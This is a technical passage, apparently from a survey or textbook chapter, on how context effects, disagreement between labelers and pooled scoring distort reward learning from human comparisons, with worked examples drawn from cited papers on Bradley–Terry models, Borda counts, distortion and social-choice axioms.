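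*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes choosing a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat, on average, in majority comparisons. In its simulation, ordinary reward learning gave nearly all the probability to the majority's favorite when the data covered two outputs. When the data included a third, it switched to the other of the first two, while the proposed method kept its choice. The simulated people's choices between the first two outputs never changed, so the reversal came from fitting one score to all the comparisons.

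Researchers have also designed tests of whether an AI labeler's preference between two options depends on the other options shown. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) has a language model rank responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions, and counts how often the order of A and B reverses. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) examines the same question in a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Software that compares these probabilities across different lists relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives.

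### Which qualities stand out

Even with only two options, the rival can affect how a person judges an option. In Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, from 1972, a person picks one desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and eliminates every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left. Features that both options share cannot eliminate either, so a choice between two options depends only on what each has and the other lacks:

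$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{\text{weight of features only A has}}{\text{weight of features only A has}+\text{weight of features only B has}}.$$

This theory explains the bus example. The two buses share everything except color, so a commuter who picks "lets me read on the way" keeps both and eliminates the car. The theory cannot explain the attraction effect, because it implies regularity.

It is also detectable in binary data. Suppose the plain answer's only distinctive feature is brevity and the gentle answer's is kindness, each with a weight of 2. A third answer is the gentle one plus a clinic's phone number, which has a weight of 0.2. The labeler always chooses the third answer over the gentle one and splits evenly between the gentle and the plain. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require the labeler to choose the third over the plain 100 percent of the time, but the labeler does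 so only 52.4 percent of the time (2.2/4.2).

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume instead that people compare two options only on the features that differ most between them. In an experiment they discuss, people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. People chose district A over B every time, B over C 67 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. These frequencies also violate strong stochastic transitivity. A's shape caves in much less or much more than B's or C's, so that feature stands out in any comparison with A. B and C look similar in many respects, so people have to weigh all the features.

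This kind of attention can produce a cycle even in someone with a consistent overall ranking. Suppose a labeler values each point in the table equally but judges any pair only on the quality where the two options differ most.

| Response | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on kindness, and C beats A on brevity. If each point of the winner's lead adds 0.2 to the log odds that it is chosen, people choose A over B 83 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent, and C over A 77 percent, although A has the highest total score and C the lowest.

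A developer who knew the labeler's rule could undo the distortion. The log odds for A over B are 1.6, and dividing them by the 8-point difference in accuracy recovers the weight of 0.2. The other two pairs give the weights for kindness and brevity in the same way. Bower and Balzano prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when the differences people attend to, across all pairs, cover every dimension of the features. They assume the rule for selecting features is known, but a developer usually has to guess it.

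Binary data often cannot show which mechanism produced the choices. A person who finds two goods incomparable and draws a new weight for each choice would produce the same frequencies as in the phone number example. The district frequencies would also arise if everyone used all the features and had a fixed ranking, with 67 percent ranking the districts ABC, 3 percent ACB and 30 percent CAB. A cycle like the one in the table rules out elimination by aspects, which cannot produce majority cycles. But Tversky's rule of thumb for gambles can produce them, as can default tendencies that vary from pair to pair.

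Asking one person to rank several responses together may help. Bower and Balzano assume that people who see all the options at once use all the features, and report that the district judgments were more reliable with larger sets. If a labeler's pairwise choices among three responses form a cycle but their ranking of all three stays the same from week to week, shifting attention is a plausible explanation for the cycle.

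### Recording the setting

To measure order effects, a developer has to vary the position of each response and record it. Suppose labelers choose A over B 75 percent of the time when A is on the left and 55 percent when it is on the right. The log odds are 1.10 and 0.20. Averaging them cancels a fixed position effect and leaves a score difference of 0.65. Half the gap between them, 0.45, is the position effect. If A had always been on the left, the developer could not have determined how much of the 1.10 came from the responses and how much from their positions. If the developer had randomized the positions but not stored them, the data would show A winning 65 percent of the time, and the position effect would be undetectable.

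A labeler's choice can also depend on how the instruction is worded. Xu and colleagues simulated their labelers by giving GPT-4 one of two instructions. When the instruction described someone looking for a concise answer, GPT-4 usually chose the brief response, and when it described someone trying to learn more, GPT-4 usually chose the informative one. The team used the second instruction 70 percent of the time. A data set that left out the instructions would show informative responses chosen about 70 percent of the time, which would look like a moderate preference for them instead of two strong preferences in opposite directions.

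Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, in robot-like tasks, human labelers' choices also respond to training and, less reliably, to the wording of the question. Spektor and colleagues report that short deadlines weaken the attraction and compromise effects. A developer can vary instructions and deadlines at random, but the user's situation is harder to account for. If labelers cannot tell from the prompt whether the user is a frightened patient or a medical student, they have to guess, and the data set does not record their guess.

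*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) makes the reward depend on the situation. In its example, a kitchen robot can pass close to a stove that is off but should keep its distance when the stove is hot. The person cares about safety equally in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more to safety when the stove is hot. The method therefore separately learns how the situation changes the importance of each feature and how the person trades the resulting features against one another.

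In a single situation, ordinary comparisons show only the product of how much a person cares about something and how much they think it is at stake. Someone who keeps the robot away from a warm stove may care a great deal about safety or may think that a warm stove is very dangerous. To separate the two, the researchers show people two scenes and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. People can also answer that the scenes are equivalent. If they always do so when the stove is off, the method learns that distance doesn't matter in that case and can apply this to people with other priorities.

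In simulations, the method learned rewards as accurately as the alternatives did, with a tenth as many preference comparisons. Twelve people also used it successfully to teach a robot their own preferences. The simulated people's preferences had exactly the structure that the method assumes, which favored it. The robot could also observe the stove's heat and the fullness of a cup, whereas a chatbot often has no comparable information about its user.

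### Errors and reasons

Whether a developer should remove a context effect depends on what the context changes. Nobody's values depend on whether a table lists options in rows or columns, so an effect that reverses when the layout is switched is hard to regard as part of those values. The side of the screen where a response appears is equally irrelevant. But the heat of a stove changes the consequences of the robot's behavior, so a reward that ignored it would be wrong.

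Menu effects can belong to either group. Huber and colleagues cite two examples in which the menu gives a person a reason to choose differently. A woman in a small town may lose interest in a hat when the shop has two of them, because someone else could buy the second one. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish may order it once the restaurant adds a dish that costs more. These people know what they want, and it depends on what else is available, so a developer who removed the effect would misrepresent their preferences.

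A menu can also provide information. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the attraction effect is larger when the manipulated feature better predicts the outcome people care about. This suggests that some people who respond to a decoy are using a cue that is often useful. The decoy could then change their beliefs about the options without changing their values. If so, telling them more about the options should shrink the effect.

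A practical test of whether a shift in someone's answers reflects their values is to show them both answers and explain what changed. A labeler who learns that they favored whichever response was on the left will probably want to correct this, while one who learns that they preferred gentleness for frightened users will probably stand by both answers. The test is less decisive when the comparison itself affects what people notice. A labeler may notice a difference in length only because two responses are side by side, whereas a chatbot's user normally sees just one. The labeler might endorse the judgment on reflection, but it may still be a poor guide to what the user would appreciate.

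### Adding sets of three

If a developer wants to recover the ranking behind context-dependent choices, pairwise comparisons may not be enough even under a simple model. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) assumes that a person deliberates with probability α and then picks the best option in the set. Otherwise, the person chooses automatically by Luce's rule, picking each option with probability proportional to a weight that may reflect how eye-catching the option is rather than how good it is.

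Two hypothetical labelers each deliberate 20 percent of the time. The first ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, but finds B and C each three times as eye-catching as A. The second ranks them B, C, A and finds them equally eye-catching.

| Choice | First labeler | Second labeler |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 40% |
| A over C | 40% | 40% |
| B over C | 60% | 60% |
| A, B, C from all three | 31%, 34%, 34% | 27%, 47%, 27% |

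The pairwise frequencies are identical, although A is the best response for the first labeler and the worst for the second. The difference appears when the labelers choose among all three responses. Adding a third option to a pair reduces the automatic choices of the original two in the same proportion. If one of the original two is the best of the three, it keeps all of the deliberate choices, so its odds against the other improve. For the first labeler, the odds of A against B and of A against C both rise from 0.67 to 0.92. For the second, the odds of B improve against both A and C.

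The opposite change ranks the remaining two responses. When B joins A and C, the second labeler's odds of choosing C over A fall from 1.5 to 1, because B takes the deliberate choices that C had been getting, so C must rank above A. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that frequencies from all pairs and all sets of three determine the whole ranking, the probability of deliberation and the relative automatic weights. These predict choices from larger sets. With a fourth response, D, that the first labeler ranks last and finds as eye-catching as B, the labeler would choose A most often, 28 percent of the time, although A loses to each of the others in pairs.

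The result depends on the model, which assumes that people deliberate equally often whatever the set. This assumption may fail if longer lists discourage careful reading. The basic version also implies regularity, so a true attraction effect would contradict it, though Masatlioglu and Vu show that an extension can allow for one. However, data from sets of three can show that a model is wrong even when it fits the pairs perfectly. The commuters' choices would contradict this model, because it requires the odds in every pair to change when the car becomes available, but the odds between the red and blue buses stay one to one. A model of differing tastes suits the commuters better, and Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that choices from sets of three can identify one such model when pairs cannot.

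## Disagreement between people

Suppose that in a polarized population, half the users of a chatbot rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a mixed population, each of the six possible rankings is equally common. A third of the mixed population ranks B first, while nobody in the polarized population does. But users split evenly on every pair in both populations, so anonymous comparisons look the same however many users contribute.

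The difference matters to a developer who can show users two responses and let them pick. In the polarized population, showing A and C gives everyone their favorite, but showing A and B does so for only half. In the mixed population, any two responses include the favorite of two thirds of users.

Adding options makes the problem worse. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways. The proportions of people with each ranking must add up to 1, so 23 of those proportions can vary freely. But four options make six pairs, so comparisons provide only six frequencies. With ten options, there are 3,628,799 free proportions and 45 frequencies. Except in extreme cases, such as unanimous agreement on every pair, many different populations fit the same data.

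### Correlated preferences

A developer can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people's utilities follow a particular distribution. In the correlated probit model, each person's utilities are a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. Each option has an average utility and a spread, and each pair of options has a correlation, which is high if people who like one option tend to like the other. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* gives the example of a fan of independent films who also likes foreign films but not Hollywood blockbusters.

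Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise frequencies can't identify this model. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same frequencies, even after the developer fixes the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale. The proof is easy when all the options have the same average utility. The difference between a person's utilities for two options then has a normal distribution centered on zero, so it is positive half the time. Every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, so the developer can't learn from the data which options the same people tend to like.

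Asking people to pick the best of three options solves this problem. People who prefer B to C either put B first or rank the options A, B, C. Therefore

$$P(A,B,C)=P(B\text{ over }C)-P(B\text{ is best of three}).$$

This gives 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the polarized population and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the mixed population. The same calculation works for the other five rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the frequencies of all rankings of three options determine every average and correlation in the model, however many options there are.

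The test gave each fitted model a person's ranking of four options and had it predict that person's choice between two others. In one simulation, all options were equally good on average but utilities were strongly correlated. Models fitted to choices from three options predicted 79 percent of choices correctly, compared with 50 percent for models fitted to pairs. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, the advantage was only 1 to 5 percentage points. On these datasets, a model that ignored correlations did almost as well as the best one because some options were much more popular than others.

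Correlations made more difference to the choice of a menu. Under the model without them, the best two kinds of sushi to offer were fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. Under the model with correlations, which was fitted to choices from three options, the best two were sea urchin and tuna, and more people in the test data found their favorite on that menu.

### Hidden groups

Another way to reduce the unknowns is to assume that people belong to a few groups, each with its own scores. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that binary comparisons are not enough to identify the hidden preferences when each user provides limited data, even with infinitely many users. In their setting, rankings of three or more responses are enough, even if incomplete.

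They use this result to adapt direct preference optimization. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which group each labeler belongs to and training a separate language model for each group. It then produces a single policy that minimizes the largest regret, which is the most that any group loses compared with the policy that suits it best.

Pairwise comparisons can sometimes reveal each group's scores if the developer knows how many groups there are. Suppose there are exactly two groups, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. With five options, there are ten pairwise frequencies and nine unknowns: four independent score gaps for each group, plus the size of one group. With four options, there are seven unknowns and only six frequencies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2022) that with five or more options, the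 frequencies determine both groups' scores, except in a vanishingly small set of special cases. But a developer seldom knows that there are exactly two groups.

Even rankings of three responses can fail to distinguish populations with different preferences. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of one population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. A second population splits evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Every set of three responses gets the same rankings in the same proportions in both populations. However, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population and D to C in the second. This difference shows up only if the same person ranks all four responses or compares both A with B and C with D.

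Li and colleagues lengthened short rankings by generating extra responses and placing them below the ones people ranked. This improved their estimates of the groups, but no person had judged the extra responses. In a check with fitted ranking models, about 81 percent of the extra responses scored below the originals, so the assumed order is usually reasonable but sometimes wrong.

### Several answers from one person

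Much of this ambiguity disappears if the data show which answers came from the same person. Suppose each user chooses between A and B and then between B and C. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the polarized population, but only a third do in the mixed population. A developer can count these combinations by storing an anonymous identifier for each user, but not from the pairs and choices alone.

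Labelers may split evenly between two responses because each of them is inconsistent, because they have firm but opposite preferences, or because a forced choice made undecided people pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these explanations. Asking a person the same question twice shows whether their answers are consistent. The table shows which further questions can distinguish the explanations.

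| Reason for the even split | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | "Undecided," if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is inconsistent | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is undecided | 50% | 50% | 100% |

For intermediate cases, let m be a person's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B. Saravanan and colleagues show that

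$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves})=\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(m),$$

where Var(m) is the variance of m across people. If half the labelers choose A 80 percent of the time and the other half choose it 20 percent of the time, two different labelers disagree 50 percent of the time. One labeler disagrees with themselves 32 percent of the time. The gap is 18 percentage points, and since m is either 0.6 or −0.6, half its variance is also 0.18.

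The calculation assumes that only a person's lasting preference links their two answers. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a firm preference. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving a long gap before repeating the question and asking other questions in between, as Tversky did with his gambles.

### What a pooled score measures

Most developers fit one score to everyone's answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that if labelers compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. The Borda count gives the same order. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to direct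 preference optimization.

The Borda count can let a majority with a mild preference outweigh a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and would lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent would gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But if everyone chooses the response they prefer, the response without the grant wins 80 percent of the time and scores ln 4, or about 1.4, higher. The difference in scores would be the same if the low-income students had gained 2,000 units.

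Average utility is not always a better goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits these people's influence, but it does so whether their preferences reflect a serious need or a fanatical opinion.

Ranking responses by average win rate also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60 percent of labelers rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The average win rates are 60 percent for A, 70 percent for B and 20 percent for C, so B ranks first. If the 60 percent pretend to prefer C to B, B's win rate falls to 40 percent and C's rises to 50 percent, so their favorite, A, ranks first.

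Pooling can also combine different criteria. In one of Anthropic's data sets, some labelers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each part of the data and to the whole, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 percent of these prompts, the model fitted to harmlessness labels for 4 percent, and the pooled model for 25 percent.

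Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A response that some labels strongly favor and others oppose gets a wide distribution, and a cautious developer can judge it by the low end. With one version of this method, the share of harmful answers that scored higher fell to 13 percent. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard pooled model. The method assumes that a person's score for one response is independent of their score for the other. The result of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues implies that pairwise data generally cannot show whether this is true, so the fitted spread can warn of disagreement but cannot reliably measure it.

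### Average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons like those in the Pell Grant example. Their proof covers people who never make mistakes. Mistakes provide some information about strength of preference, but not enough to recover average utility.

To see why, suppose each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each utility difference multiplied by a consistency of 5. Someone who prefers A by 1 chooses A 99.3 percent of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.1 chooses B 62.2 percent of the time. If 19.9 percent of people are in the first group and the rest are in the second, choices split evenly between A and B, but A's average utility is higher by 0.199 − 0.080, or about 0.12. If A and B are swapped throughout, choices still split evenly, but B's average utility is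 higher by about 0.12. Anonymous comparisons look identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those comparisons and picks the response with the higher average utility in one case must pick the response with the lower average in the other.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how costly such mistakes can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each person makes one comparison and has consistency β, every method has a distortion of at least

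$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

When β is 5, the bound is about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method achieves only about 40 percent of the highest possible average utility. The bound rises with consistency because more consistent people make fewer errors, and errors are the only evidence in these data of how strong a preference is.

Ordinary reward learning has a worst-case distortion of roughly β or more, about twice the minimum. When the developer limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, this distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper limit even when β is fixed. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average, stays close to the minimum in all these cases. These worst-case results don't show how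 much average utility a typical chatbot loses.

With enough repeated answers from each person, a developer can recover the order of average utilities by estimating how strongly each person prefers one option and averaging the estimates across people. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repetitions this takes for each combination of person, task and pair. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two of the AI models being ranked. The obvious method of averaging each person's estimates needs repetitions that grow at least in proportion to 1/Δ². Each person's estimate is biased when it comes from only a few answers, and averaging over more people does not remove the bias.

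One of their corrections nearly eliminates it. If an option wins W of d comparisons, the usual estimate of the log odds is ln(W/(d − W)), which is infinite when it wins them all. Aiyer and Shao replace this with

$$H_W-H_{d-W},\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,$$

with $H_0=0$. Three wins out of three then give an estimate of 1.83. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repetitions needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/Δ). They prove that no method can improve on this rate.

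Even this may be hard in practice. The method needs several votes by the same person on the same task and pair, but an early Chatbot Arena data set contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. The method also assumes that everyone is equally consistent, and to a known degree, so people who answer more consistently would again seem to care more.

### When the majority reveals the average

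A developer with anonymous data can still recover the order of average utilities by assuming that disagreement is symmetric. For any two responses, the difference in utility must be a given amount above the average difference for as many people as it is the same amount below. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that the majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

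Suppose two responses have the same average utility. Symmetry means that for every person who favors the first by some amount, another favors the second by the same amount, so their choices cancel and the population splits evenly. If the first response's utility then rises by the same amount for everyone, each person becomes more likely to choose it, and it wins a majority. The Pell Grant example violates symmetry because a few people gain a great deal and nobody loses a comparable amount.

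Even when disagreement is symmetric, the usual fit can rank responses incorrectly. Aouad and colleagues show that for linear utilities and normally distributed features, the fit gives people less weight the more predictable their choices are. Doubling the strength of someone's preferences therefore less than doubles their influence.

Their sign estimator instead chooses scores that match the direction of as many labels as possible, however large the score gaps are. If utilities are linear in known features, it recovers the relative weights of the features in the average utility. But its error shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels.

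The team tested the estimator on simulated people modeled on real ones, without assuming their disagreement was symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 12 to 8 percent. The method can therefore help even if the symmetry assumption does not hold exactly. However, anonymous comparisons provide no general way to check this assumption, and it is least plausible when a response matters greatly to a small group.

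### Majorities and unanimous preferences

Majority preferences do not always form a ranking. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, as with the professor's meeting places. Social choice theorists, who study how groups should make decisions, call a scoring method Condorcet consistent if a response that beats every other response always scores highest. The pooled fit fails this requirement in the example of misreporting, where A beats both B and C with 60 percent of the vote but B scores highest.

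A weaker requirement is that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. The Borda count always meets this requirement, so if labelers compare all pairs equally often, a model that can give each response any score meets it too. But real reward models compute scores from features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it by the Bradley–Terry method or a broad class of similar methods can produce scores that violate unanimous preferences.

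The proof uses responses with two features, such as detail and warmth. Suppose 60 percent of people value detail and warmth equally, and 40 percent dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks these A, B, C, and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A. Since every pair splits 60 to 40 in the same direction, the best-fitting scores are equally spaced, which requires weights of about 0.27 on detail and 0 on warmth. Suppose a new version of C has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. The larger group prefers it to C because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less detail. Everyone prefers the new version, but the reward model scores it lower than C. Ge and colleagues show that this mistake can persist even when the training data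 include such comparisons, because a tiny difference between two responses has little effect on the fit.

More flexible models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can fail even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They suggest that disagreement limits the size of the fitted weights, so that comparisons that are common or involve large differences outweigh the others. When the reward is a weighted sum, unanimity holds under further conditions if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount. Even then, the reward can go against majority preferences.

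With thousands of labelers, few comparisons are unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to principles instead of people. If a developer collects separate labels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a response that is better on all three could still get a lower reward than the alternative.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a reward has to depart from a weighted sum of features to respect unanimous and majority preferences. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so if a group prefers the middle response, that response's score needs a correction. The corrections apply only to responses in the data, so a developer can't use them to score new ones. The paper therefore also presents a way to choose feature weights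 that violate fewer of these preferences without corrections, although removing the remaining violations can take a larger total correction. On a real data set labeled by individual people, these weights produced 16 percent fewer violations than the usual fit, which suggests that such violations also occur outside constructed examples.

### One label per pair

Reward learning produces useful chatbots despite these failures. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that it succeeds partly because developers usually collect only one label per pair. Every recorded frequency is then 0 or 100 percent, and a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. When a pair has several labels, the researchers propose replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting. This ranks responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule) and puts A first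 in the example where the pooled fit chose B.

The argument about single labels is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the winner in the recorded data. In that example, suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. B wins both of its own 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24 percent. So A, which a majority prefers to each of the others, is less likely to win than B. The guarantee also assumes that labelers have compared every pair, but in typical data each response appears in only one comparison.

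A majority vote over many labels avoids the first problem but hides how many people disagreed. In the Pell Grant example, the recorded label would be the high-income students' choice, and the data would not show that a fifth of users wanted the other response.
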